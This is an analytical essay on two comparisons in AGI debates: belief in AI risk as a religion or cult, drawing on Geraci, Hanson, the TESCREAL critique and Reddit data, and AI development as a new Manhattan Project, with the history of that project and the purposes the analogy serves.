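# AI Risk as Religion and AI Labs as the Manhattan Project: Two Comparisons and What They Do

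## What the comparisons claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people can, though definitions differ. Two comparisons recur in public argument about AGI. Critics liken the expectation that it will arrive soon to a religion or a cult. Developers, officials and critics compare building it to the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that produced the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

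Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, made the religious comparison in an interview that Fox News posted on 16 September 2026. He was criticising effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find how to do the most good and that funds much of the research on AI safety. He called it "a religion, a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult", according to Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026), and urged Americans not to take its predictions at face value. The Manhattan Project comparison appears in the executive order that President Donald Trump signed in November 2025 to launch the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to scientific research. The order describes the race for dominance in AI as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", according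 to Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*.

People in these debates also discuss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, and existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. A person's timelines are their estimate of when AGI will arrive. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work in developing AI, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. This figure is an estimate of existential risk and includes no timeline.

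Critics apply the religious label to two camps. One hopes for AGI and expects it to end disease, scarcity and perhaps death. The other fears it, and opponents call its members "doomers", often with hostility. Sankar was attacking the fearful camp. One day later, in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) attacked the hopeful one, warning people who work on technology policy about a "cult of AI" among billionaires who want to build AGI as fast as possible. Despite their quarrel, both camps "proclaim the technology's awesome power", as Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* observes. Evidence that AGI is impossible or very distant would therefore count against both, while evidence that it will be easy to control would count only against the fearful camp.

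### Four claims in one phrase

"It's a religion" can mean that belief in AGI resembles religion in its content. An article in Vox illustrates this with a riddle in which someone promises you a paradise without sickness or death within ten years, and you must guess whether the speaker is a preacher or an AI researcher. The article also compares uploading minds to eternal life, and a machine that calculates the best decision to the final judgement. It quotes Robert Geraci, a religious studies scholar who traces such visions to Jewish and Christian apocalyptic traditions. A critic of this claim would have to show that the parallels are loose, or that they hold for any forecast of very large change.

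A different claim is that people believe in AGI because the belief meets a religious need. The same article reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, once mused on Twitter that much of the enthusiasm for AGI might be "misplaced religious impulses from people brought up in a secular culture". Believers who reached their view reluctantly, or who revise it when technical results disappoint them, are evidence against this claim.

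A critic may instead mean that the groups around the belief behave like cults, controlling their members and punishing doubt. The evidence for or against this is how the groups treat people who disagree or leave. Finally, a critic may mean that the belief is false. Sankar made this claim when he spoke of prophecies with "no rooting in a technical reality", and only technical evidence could settle whether he was right.

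Speakers often move between these claims within a sentence, as Sankar did. Yet a belief can resemble religion, satisfy a religious need and belong to a cult, and still be true. Suppose the leader of a closed sect teaches that a comet will destroy the world next March. He copied the teaching from the Book of Revelation, his followers joined because they were afraid of death, and he forbids them to see their families. If astronomers then measure the orbit of a real comet and find that it will hit the Earth in March, the sect is right that a comet is coming, even though all three claims are also true of it.

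A definition of AGI can also contain part of the critic's conclusion. Maréchal describes AGI as a class of "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings", but under the definition given above, an AGI need be none of these things. Anyone who starts from her description will naturally see AGI as a god, so it matters whether a given believer expects such a being or a machine that can do office work and research.

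### When the origin of a belief counts against it

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a reverie about a snake seizing its own tail. An essay on Read the Sequences, a site that collects texts from the rationalist community (the network around the forum LessWrong, devoted to better reasoning and early to worry about AI), argues that the source of Kekulé's idea no longer matters because experiments have firmly established the structure. Where such clear evidence is missing, the essay adds, people do need to ask where an idea came from and whether they can trust its source. Forecasts of AGI mostly lack such evidence, because nobody can yet check them against the outcome.

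A debunking argument tries to show that a belief is unjustified because of what caused it. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, the philosopher Kahane (2011) divides it into two premises and a conclusion. The causal premise is that some process explains why a person believes a proposition. The epistemic premise is that this process is "off track", meaning that it does not follow the truth. The conclusion is that the person's belief is unjustified. His simplest example is someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. A more realistic one is a doting mother who admires what her son does but would have admired the opposite just as much.

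The mother's case gives the condition under which debunking has force: the cause would have produced the belief whether or not the belief were true. Probability makes the effect precise. Suppose you want to know whether some proposition *p* is true and you learn that an expert believes it. Your odds on *p* should change by the factor

P(expert believes *p* | *p* is true) ÷ P(expert believes *p* | *p* is false).

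If the expert's belief comes entirely from a fear of death that would operate whether or not *p* is true, the two probabilities are equal and the factor is 1. Someone who gave *p* a 20 per cent chance beforehand should still give it 20 per cent, because the expert's conviction is not evidence either way. Much of the public alarm about AGI rests on deference to insiders, and the writer in Prospect complains of a prevailing assumption that the people who make the technology must know best. A successful debunking argument would remove that reason for alarm but would not affect any technical argument.

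This kind of argument is hard to make successfully. Kahane points out that every belief has some irrelevant causes. Einstein might never have taken up physics had he been a better musician, but that doesn't count against relativity. To undermine a belief, the off-track cause must leave no room for a process that does follow the truth. The argument therefore fails against someone who was first drawn to the subject by fear but now holds the belief because of good reasons found later. The causal premise also needs evidence. Freud traced belief in God to inherited guilt over the murder of a primal father. According to the Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), this account would undermine religious belief if it were true, but few scientists now take it seriously. Clark's passing remark about religious impulses is not enough to support the premise either.

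Kahane notes that debunking can be used against either side. If a longing for significance can explain why someone believes that AGI is near, then a wish for an undisturbed life, or a stake in a business that regulation would hurt, can explain why someone else denies it.

### Definitions of religion and of cult

Whether belief in AGI counts as a religion depends on how one defines religion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion* describes two main kinds of definition. Substantive definitions require belief in a distinctive sort of reality. For the anthropologist Edward Tylor, this was spiritual beings; later scholars widened it to include impersonal powers such as karma or the Dao. Functional definitions are based on what a form of life does for people. The sociologist Émile Durkheim counted as religion any system of practices that unites people in a single moral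 community, and the theologian Paul Tillich counted whatever concern organises a person's values. Marxism, nationalism and even capitalism can be religions on a functional definition, but not on Tylor's.

Other scholars no longer look for a single essential feature of religion. One version of this approach uses five typical features: belief in powers beyond the empirical world, ethical norms, worship rituals, a belief that taking part brings benefits, and a sense of being a distinct community. A form of life with at least three of these is a religion, though exactly three makes it a borderline case. One with two is at most a "quasi-religion". The table applies these tests to belief in AGI.

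| Test | What it requires | Does belief in AGI pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Tylor | Spiritual beings | No. An AGI would be a machine that engineers build and run on physical hardware. |
| Durkheim | Practices that unite a moral community | Perhaps, for close-knit rationalist or effective altruist circles. No, for an investor who merely has short timelines. |
| Tillich | A concern that organises a person's values | Yes, for people who have arranged their lives around AGI. |
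| Five features | At least three of the five | Borderline. Committed groups have ethical norms and a sense of community, and some members expect personal benefits; worship and non-empirical powers are missing. |

The verdict changes from row to row, although the facts about believers stay the same. On the functional tests, it also changes from person to person, so a critic who relies on them has to say which believers they mean. The functional tests are also easy to pass. The literature that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys applies the word "religion" even to celebrity fandom, without implying that the celebrities do not exist.

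"Cult" is a narrower word, at least when scholars and clinicians use it carefully. It describes how a group treats its members and has little to do with doctrine. According to Psychiatric Times, some scholars of religion prefer the neutral term "new religious movement", while many clinicians keep "cult" for highly manipulative groups that exploit their members. The same article describes a statistical study of 308 former members of 101 groups, which found four factors: compliance, exploitation, mind control and anxious dependency. Because the sample consisted of people who had left, it may well overrepresent bad experiences.

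The sociologist Janja Lalich compiled a longer list, reproduced in the Parliament of Victoria's *Characteristics Associated with Cultic Groups*. It includes unquestioning commitment to a leader who answers to no authority, punishment of doubt, detailed control over work, marriage and dress, pressure to cut ties with family, and fear of reprisal for leaving. Lalich warns that the list is not a "cult scale" and that groups lie on a continuum. Some of her items fit many ordinary organisations, since a start-up may demand extreme hours, recruit non-stop and focus constantly on making money, and many charities aim to save humanity. The items about dissent, outside ties and leaving are the ones that separate a high-demand group from an intense workplace. By that standard, neither Sankar nor Maréchal gives the evidence their phrases would need, since both attack a set of ideas and the influence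 of the people who hold them.

### What the Manhattan Project was

In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with help from the physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and that German physicists were studying it. Roosevelt at first provided only limited funding. The full-scale programme began in 1942, after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and the Army Corps of Engineers ran it under Brigadier General Leslie Groves, according to Fehner and Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2012), a history for the US Department of Energy. The first test, called Trinity, was in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. According to Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?*, the initial blasts killed about 110,000 people. A year later Congress moved control of the programme from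 the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

The Manhattan Project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944. The historian Wellerstein estimates in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) that high turnover brought the total to about 485,000 by August 1945, or one in every 250 Americans. The project cost about $2 billion (roughly $30 billion in 2012 money), a little under 1 per cent of American spending on the war.

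In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein describes how secrecy shaped the whole project. Officials deliberately kept information from Congress, and the cost rose to five times the original estimate of $400 million without open debate. Soviet spies still infiltrated the project. The Americans feared a German bomb, but Germany explored the possibility without ever committing the resources for a production programme. By the time this was clear, the Americans had turned their attention to Japan, and when a group of scientists in Chicago tried to discuss this shift, the people in power did not take their proposals seriously.

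### What the analogy asserts, and what people use it for

Comparing AI to the Manhattan Project may be a claim about scale, which is the easiest claim to check. Members of the Trump administration compared the Genesis Mission in scale to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme (McKenzie, *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, 2025). In July 2026 the administration announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to expand the mission (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). That is about a sixth of the Manhattan Project's cost in 2012 dollars, without adjusting for inflation since then. This estimate is rough because the announcement covers an expansion and leaves out private spending, but public funding so far does not support the officials' comparison.

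The analogy may also assert a race in which a rival is close and whoever finishes first will hold decisive power. The history is awkward for this argument because the German programme the Americans were racing barely existed. For AI, evidence about what the rival is building would test the claim. People who take the rivalry seriously may still reject the Manhattan Project as a model. Fortune (2025) reported that Eric Schmidt, formerly head of Google, and two co-authors warned in March 2025 that treating the AI race like a Manhattan Project could backfire.

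The Manhattan Project comparison may also be about danger. Before Trinity, scientists at Los Alamos discussed whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and dismissed the possibility as extremely remote. According to the Mint column *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, opponents of AI regulation cite the episode as proof that exotic fears accompany every breakthrough. The columnist replies that only a few of the bomb's scientists held that fear, and that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, overrode it after reviewing the calculations. This is a good reply, because researchers have no agreed calculation that could dispel the fear about AI in the same way, and Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent is a personal judgement.

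The last claim is about the scientists' moral position, and people draw opposite lessons from it. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, asks why people at AI companies keep building what they think might destroy civilisation, and finds their answers "eerily similar" to those of the bomb's makers. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, published in Common Dreams, argues from the history that scientists have real influence and so bear a heavy responsibility. People can thus use the comparison to excuse AI developers, as forced to act by events, or to accuse them. The column in Mint accuses them, on the grounds that the bomb's makers worked under the pressure of a war that was killing millions and AI developers do not.

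These claims are independent. Someone can believe that AI is as dangerous as the bomb and still deny that any race justifies building it.

People also use the analogy for different purposes. Tallarita uses it to describe and explain a puzzling kind of conduct, with the bomb as a precedent. The historian Tooze (2026) argues in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* that even this use has a slant, because listeners know that humanity survived the nuclear arms race, which makes the analogy implicitly reassuring. An employer can use it to recruit engineers by offering them a place in history. A founder can use it to attract backers, as when Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in a 2015 email to Elon Musk. Anyone who wants public money or a change of policy can use it to lobby. Lobbyists had overused the phrase well before the present AI boom. In his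 Federation of American Scientists essay, Wellerstein found calls for a new Manhattan Project almost every week, for causes from cancer to nutritional supplements. Others lobby against the phrase, including Gibbons (2026), who argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

A speaker's purpose does not make the Manhattan Project analogy wrong, for the same reason that a believer's motive does not make a belief false. But a listener who knows the purpose can check whether the speaker has left out history that doesn't serve it. The government owned the original project, the military commanded it, and the state afterwards held a monopoly on atomic research. A founder who invokes the project's urgency and genius, but wants none of that control over his own company, is using only the parts of the history that suit him.

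## Scholars of religion on the belief in thinking machines

The scholarly version of the religious comparison predates the present AI boom. Early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism was the belief that God was about to overturn the present order. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three elements of it: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found the same three in popular science books about robots and AI. He published the argument in a journal for scholars of religion and expanded it into a book in 2010.

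Geraci's ancient sources include 2 Baruch, 4 Ezra, 1 Enoch, the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation. His modern sources are mainly two books each by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, popularised Moravec's ideas in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The "singularity" is the moment when machine intelligence rapidly surpasses human intelligence. The table is based on Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010).

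| Element | Ancient texts | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Alienation | Evil forces make good people suffer. | Bodies make people slow to learn and quick to forget, and then they die. |
| New world | God founds a kingdom free of evil. | Machine intelligence spreads through the universe and turns it into a thinking computer. |
| New bodies | People receive glorified, angelic bodies. | People copy ("upload") their minds into machines and live on as software. |
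| Why it is certain | God has planned it. | Evolution and accelerating technical progress lead there inevitably. |

In the modern version, Geraci told Broadband Breakfast's *AI Apocalypse?*, writers "slide out God and slide in" a cosmic law of science.

Some of the parallels are specific. Moravec and Kurzweil expect future minds to resurrect the dead by simulating them, and they count the copy as the same person because they think identity lies in a pattern of neurons. Moravec also expects people to live comfortably on Earth among helpful robots before they give up their biological bodies. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) likens such two-stage histories to the Christian belief that Jesus will reign on Earth for a thousand years before its final destruction and the creation of the New Jerusalem.

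### What the language gains its authors

Almost all of these writers reject the God of the Bible, but Geraci argues that they use biblical themes of salvation to give their books cultural authority, and that this authority brings them influence and money. Congress invited Kurzweil to speak for a nanotechnology bill that became law in December 2003, and Geraci credits advocacy by Kurzweil and others with doubling federal spending on nanotechnology research. Kurzweil's Singularity University opened at a NASA research park with funding from Google, and more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme.

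These facts show that Kurzweil was influential, but not that the promise of salvation persuaded people, because nanotechnology also promised better medicines and materials, which any legislator might want. To separate the two effects, someone would have to compare how audiences receive similar forecasts with and without the promise of eternal life. Geraci credits the authors with intellectual honesty about their spiritual claims, and Kurzweil openly calls his work a "spiritual quest".

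Geraci has a better test in Japan, where religion is different. Shinto finds sacred power (*kami*) in rocks and trees and also in manufactured things. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Japanese writers could give robots a religious meaning without promising anyone an escape from the body. One would expect this if a society's religion shapes its hopes for machines. The evidence is thin, though. Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, and Geraci says that scholars have no idea how, for example, India's religious traditions might affect robotics there. His thesis would be weaker if people with no Jewish or Christian background often arrived at Moravec's vision independently.

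### What resemblance can prove

Geraci's comparison of texts establishes that the writing of Moravec and Kurzweil shares a structure with religious writing. But his three general elements are loose enough to fit some ordinary projects. The doctors who eradicated smallpox by 1980 were unhappy with a world in which it killed children. They wanted a world without it, and they altered people's bodies by vaccination so that people could live safely in that world.

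The comparison also applies only to people who think like the authors Geraci chose. Someone who expects software to do most office work within ten years, but has no view about uploading minds, shares none of the three elements. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone believes the world will end but doesn't expect a kingdom to follow.

Geraci's later essay *Engineering Prophecies* considered whether the forecasts are true. He wrote that the religious parallels cast doubt on them, since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true (an argument from base rates that others have developed at length). He conceded that Kurzweil and Moravec differ from prophets in an important way, because they extrapolate from measurable progress in computing rather than report a vision. He objected on technical grounds that exponential growth cannot last, that resources run out, and that the suggested email replies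 Kurzweil's team at Google was then producing were a long way from godlike machines. The point about email has dated badly now that chatbots write whole programs. Still, these are the right kind of objections because they don't depend on the parallel with religion.

Forecasts of climate disaster show that a prediction's resemblance to religious prophecy reveals little about whether it is true. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the apocalyptic claims of evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers. Its author worries that religious narratives have led the philosopher Toby Ord to overstate the danger of AI relative to climate change. But climate scientists also warn of a ruined world and call on people to change how they live, and people believe them because of their measurements. A critic of AI forecasts therefore has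 to examine the measurements behind those forecasts too.

### The line from medieval monks to Kurzweil

In 2023 a writer for Vox, drawing on the historian David Noble's book *The Religion of Technology*, argued that ideas about AI resemble Christianity because they descend from it. The ninth-century philosopher John Scotus Eriugena held that Adam was like God partly in being a maker, so people could recover Adam's perfection by cultivating the "mechanical arts". Monasteries that joined prayer to work then became centres of engineering. In the thirteenth century Roger Bacon sought an elixir that would bring about something like the resurrection Paul describes. Francis Bacon later rejected alchemy but still prophesied that technology would overcome death. The writer traces this line to Kurzweil and the technology leaders he has influenced.

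The article is for general readers. The writer says there is nothing wrong with an idea being religious, and wants readers to see that particular people shaped these visions for their own ends, so others are free to choose different ones.

The article's weak point is its claim that technologists' ideas descend from Christian thought. The writer had at first supposed that religious thinkers and technologists reached similar answers separately, because both were anxious about death, judgement and the meaning of life, and that explanation is still possible. The article's own examples include Jewish tales of the golem, a clay figure that a rabbi brings to life, and rumours that Muslims had made talking mechanical heads. A shared human preoccupation explains these at least as well as a line of Christian thought does. To prove descent, a historian has to show who read whom. One known influence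 on Moravec is the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who was not a religious thinker but may have passed on Christian themes.

Even a perfect account of where the forecasts came from would not settle whether they are true, because the lineage traced here includes both failed and fulfilled hopes. Roger Bacon's elixir never worked, but Francis Bacon's hope that science would bring "the relief of man's estate" has largely been met.

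Jack Clark's remark about "misplaced religious impulses" is a claim about psychology, and an insider has little reason to invent one about his own industry. But he hedged it with "Sometimes I think", and he was describing "breathless enthusiasm", so his remark doesn't cover people who are afraid of AI. If he is right that AGI fills a gap left by religion, practising believers should be less drawn to it than secular people with the same technical knowledge. A survey could test this, but neither Clark nor Vox offers evidence on it.

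Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI can be seen as a millenarian project because AGI "always seems to be in the future". Millenarianism is the belief that a total and imminent change will end the present order and bring salvation or ruin. Millenarian movements have flourished in times of social stress because they promise a solution from outside. AI fits this description awkwardly, since engineers build it themselves and can test each version, whereas the followers of a prophet can only wait. The timing also isn't particular to AGI, because every technology is in the future until somebody makes it work.

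### The TESCREAL argument

Geraci and Robinson report that Syed Mustafa Ali faulted Geraci's account for leaving out the history and politics of race and colonialism, and they welcome the criticism. In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a different account of where these ideas came from, and race is central to it.

Gebru and Torres's acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these are movements to improve or extend human life by technology, or to reason about humanity's long-term future. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces the paper in which they argue that the values behind much of the drive for AGI go back to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. They say that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other attitudes remain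 widespread in the movement, and that its members use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. They urge AI researchers to work on defined tasks that allow for safety protocols.

The causal claim requires evidence that these ideologies motivate the people who decide to build AGI. A summary by Globaia adds the caveat that many people working on AI do not know how close they are to the ideologies, and that the paper is about what drives the race. The distinction is fair, because an engineer can serve a purpose that somebody else has set. The relevant evidence is therefore what founders and funders read, wrote and paid for. It also has to rule out the simpler explanation that a company pursues AGI because it expects to make a great deal of money.

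The most serious difficulty is that eugenic origins do not settle whether AGI is worth building. They are a reason to look for bad values, for instance in how someone decides whose interests count, but a critic still has to show that those values influence a present decision.

This objection does not undermine Gebru and Torres's advice, because the advice does not depend on the history. An engineer can argue, without mentioning eugenics, that nobody knows how to write a safety test for a system with no defined task. Gebru and Torres weaken the point when they call AGI a "presumably all-knowing system", because a program that is far from all-knowing can still be hard to test if people use it for everything.

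### What people say about AI on Reddit

All the work so far relies on books and articles by prominent people. *Prompts and Prayers* (Cheres, Groza and colleagues, 2026) looks at what ordinary users write on Reddit. It uses the name "GPTheology" for the perception of AI as divine, with ChatGPT and similar programs as oracles.

They searched six forums, from r/singularity and r/Transhumanism to r/Christianity, for phrases in four groups: AI as a god, AI as a saviour, prophecies about AI, and prayer or ritual. The phrases included "worship AI", "Church of AI" and "upload my mind", but also "I talk to ChatGPT every day". For each group they took the 30 top-ranked posts from the relevant forums, with up to ten comments each, and collected 2,051 texts in total. A language model, Llama 3 8B, extracted the "religious or spiritual points" from these texts as 7,857 short statements. A clustering program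 repeatedly merged the most similar statements under summaries that a language model wrote, until 29 trees of related ideas remained. The researchers then labelled the main clusters with building blocks of religion, such as miracles, prophets and life after death.

Scholars of religion describe four themes. Users write about the singularity as an apocalypse, and one calls it the "Rapture of the Nerds". They hope that AI will save them from death or from work. Some treat prompting a chatbot as a kind of prayer. Christians disagree about whether AI is a tool for ministry or a sign of the Antichrist.

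The study shows that such talk exists and what it is like. It cannot show how common it is, because the researchers searched for religious language and then asked a model to extract religious points from the results. Their search terms guaranteed that they would find users with a religious vocabulary, so finding it does not confirm, as they say it does, that the framing "arose organically". They also do not report checking the model's extractions against human readings. A better design would take a random sample of posts about AI, count the share that use religious language, and do the same for a topic such as nuclear fusion.

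The sample also mixes people with opposite attitudes. The user who warned of a "Cyborg Theocracy" was accusing others of treating AI policy as scripture. The Christians who fear the Antichrist already have a religion, and they see AI as the enemy in it. Other users were joking, like the one who says "please" to chatbots so that the AI revolution will spare him. Farsight's *Deus in Machina*, an interview with the anthropologist Beth Singler, opens with the more modest explanation that people use familiar symbols when they try to say what AI means. Someone who calls a future machine a god may just have no other word for something much more powerful than people.

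### Interviews and fieldwork

In an essay that the Social Science Research Council published in June 2026, the sociologist Stef Aupers returned to about 40 in-depth interviews he had conducted in Silicon Valley during four months of fieldwork that began in 2001. His interviewees worked on computing, nanotechnology, virtual reality and AI. Some saw technology as a path to personal salvation. One programmer, who called himself "Reason", told him, "I will become a god!"

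By contrast, some programmers at firms such as Apple and Microsoft said advanced software was so unpredictable that it seemed alive. A software designer in Sunnyvale expected people to one day deal with an AI as their ancestors dealt with spirits, by talking to it and bargaining with it. Aupers calls this outlook animism, the belief that spirits inhabit material things. He explains it with the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski's theory that people turn to magic when they face a world they can't understand or control.

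The programmers turned to the language of spirits because their software was hard to predict. Unlike a fear of death, this cause of belief has some connection with the facts. To debunk the belief, a critic has to show that the programmers concluded more than the software's unpredictability justified.

Aupers calls the evidence for techno-religion "overly anecdotal" and accepts that AI animism falls outside the usual scholarly concept of religion, since it has no long tradition, institutions or established doctrines. He argues that scholars should update the concept, so his conclusion also depends on how religion is defined.

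Singler's fieldwork compared the two camps. She attended a two-day conference in Britain for transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome limits such as ageing and death, and found an audience of up to about 60, most of them young white men. She also followed discussions on LessWrong, where expectations were much darker. According to Geraci and Robinson's summary, she concluded that anxiety underlies both the hope and the fear. Finding anxiety behind a belief does little to debunk it, however, because anxiety can be the result of a belief as well as its cause, as when people learn of a real danger.

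Hardly any of this research covers the people who now build advanced AI. Singler comes closest to studying those who assess its risks, since some of them write on LessWrong, but she studied what people post there, not how a laboratory estimates risk. Aupers interviewed people in AI 25 years ago, and Geraci interviewed AI researchers for *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Stories about today's developers, such as those of the "Feel the AGI" chants at OpenAI, can't replace research on a sample of them.

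Geraci's findings among engineers count somewhat against a strong version of his thesis. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked, many people there told him that they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. In his survey of robot hobbyists, 30 per cent had read at least one of the apocalyptic books, though this does not show that they believed what they read. In 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum ran a special report on the singularity, and most of its contributors thought the event was very distant or impossible. Geraci takes the report as a sign that engineers took the idea seriously. He also says that Western robotics research does not depend on the religious promises.

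### Hanson on AGI as a sacred thing

In *AGI Is Sacred*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that people treat AGI as sacred, a religious comparison that does not depend on Christian texts or on anyone's fear of death. People treat a thing as sacred, in his sense, when they value it especially highly, set it sharply apart from ordinary things, and idealise it as free of decay, mess and internal conflict. They refuse to put a price on it or trade it for ordinary goods, prefer intuition to calculation, and trust its priests.

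Hanson claims that this attitude pushes beliefs towards extremes. Ancient peoples had many gods of varying ability. Christians came to believe in a single God who was all-powerful, all-knowing and unchanging, which Hanson thinks went far beyond what they had learned from that God's recorded actions. He believes enthusiasts have taken their beliefs about AI to similar extremes. He starts from a default forecast that extends past trends, and lists thirteen ways discussions of AI risk depart from it. The table gives five.

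| Feature | Hanson's default forecast | AGI as people imagine it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Many systems, which rival organisations control | One system, perhaps more capable than the rest of the world together |
| Range | Mostly narrow tasks | At least as good as people at everything |
| Ageing | Software decays and newer systems replace it | It stays effective for ever |
| Unity | Tools that work together imperfectly | A single coherent plan with no internal conflict |
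| Pace | Roughly steady improvement | A sudden leap with little warning |

Hanson's default forecast is that AI systems will reach human level on many tasks and then improve further, and that economic growth may speed up enormously. He treats the sacred attitude toward AI as a bias with a known direction. A listener who accepts his argument should therefore discount the claims that AGI will be unique, flawless and sudden, but can still expect AI to change the world.

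Some of the thirteen features have a non-religious explanation. Economists, for example, routinely model shoppers as perfectly consistent because it makes the mathematics easier. Hanson also lists never lying among the perfections that Christians gave their God, but the AGI of the risk debate is a superb liar, so this feature counts against the comparison. He drew up his list after the discussions had taken place, so it cannot count as a successful prediction.

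His definition does lead to predictions about conduct, and the evidence is mostly against them. People who held AGI sacred should dislike putting a price on it or making calculations about it. Yet companies sell access to their most advanced systems, and people who worry about AI, including Hinton, have put percentages on human extinction. His default forecast has a mixed record so far. Rival companies do offer competing systems, as he expected, but a single chatbot now handles a far wider range of work than "relatively narrow tasks" suggests.

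The political theorist Elke Schwarz told Vox that "if something is sacred it's worth doing the worst things for". An investigator could therefore also look for developers who accept harms for AGI that they would not accept for any other product. Hanson's essay contains no evidence that developers do this.

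## The "AI Messiah" debate over past failed prophecies

The religious comparison can also be a statistical argument. People have often prophesied the end of the world and have always been wrong, so a new prophecy of the same kind is probably wrong too. Briggs (2022) made this argument in *The AI messiah*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Briggs asked readers to imagine a man who says that God is coming to Earth, perhaps in 200 years but perhaps in 20. The man says that if people have prepared, they will live in heaven on Earth and their descendants may spread across the galaxy. If they haven't, they will all die, or worse. Briggs claimed that most arguments for spending heavily on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) have this form. He gave such arguments a weight "very close to zero", because humanity had heard many of them and all had been false. Surveys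 of worried experts would not change his view much either, since people who deferred to the experts inside earlier movements ended up wrong.

A claim's reference class is the set of past cases someone groups it with, and the base rate is the share of those cases that proved true. Forecasters call a judgement based on the base rate an outside view, and one based on the details of the case an inside view. Briggs's reference class contains every claim that a god-like being is coming, possibly soon, and will bring heaven or ruin depending on what people do before it arrives. He accepted that some readers had inside-view reasons for treating AI as an exception.

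### What the commenters replied

One commenter answered with three warnings that a sensible person might have dismissed. In 1519 a scout tells the Aztec court that strangers have landed in giant boats, and some priests think a god has returned. The priests have been wrong many times, so the court ignores the report and loses its empire. In 1942 a physicist says atomic weapons are coming, in 10 years or 100, and that humanity might go extinct if it doesn't prepare. In January 2020 a doctor says a new disease could kill millions unless the government locks down a whole province. The commenter concluded that the wider class of incredible-sounding warnings includes some important ones that proved right.

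The commenter picked these cases because they came true. They show that the base rate is not zero, but estimating it would also require counting the scouts, physicists and doctors whose warnings proved false. The physicist has also been only half right so far, since the weapons arrived within three years but extinction has not happened. A more useful point is that all three had already seen part of the cause (the ships, the splitting of uranium in a laboratory, the first patients), while a preacher who works from scripture has seen nothing comparable.

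Another commenter made this point by extending Briggs's parable. If the man showed that anyone can pray to the approaching god and get real benefits, that companies have made billions from industrial prayer, and that the prayers work better every year, you would take him seriously. That is right, but the working prayers would show only that something is there, not that it will soon be all-powerful or that it will kill the unprepared. An AI that writes good software is limited evidence in the same way.

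A commenter who was planning a career in AI safety argued that deferring to surface resemblance leads to absurd results. Someone who always did so would have to believe that there is a one-in-three chance they are asleep, and that Christianity is 31.1 per cent likely to be the correct religion. These examples are absurd because the person ignores other evidence, which Briggs was not doing. He replied that humility is a matter of degree and that he had more of it than the commenter. The commenter also granted that some humility is wise, because clever arguments for false conclusions are common and people often cannot find the flaw. The examples therefore rule out relying on the base rate alone, but it can still be the starting point.

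The same commenter then argued that the AI safety community deserves trust because it reasons better than millenarian groups do. The commenter said its members think for longer, invite criticism, and practise calibration, which means matching their stated confidence to how often they turn out to be right. This argument is circular if the only evidence for these methods is that they led to the correct view of AI, or that they look good to the people who use them. The commenter wrote that the community is clearly better than most millenarians "from the inside", but most millenarians would probably say something similar about their own group.

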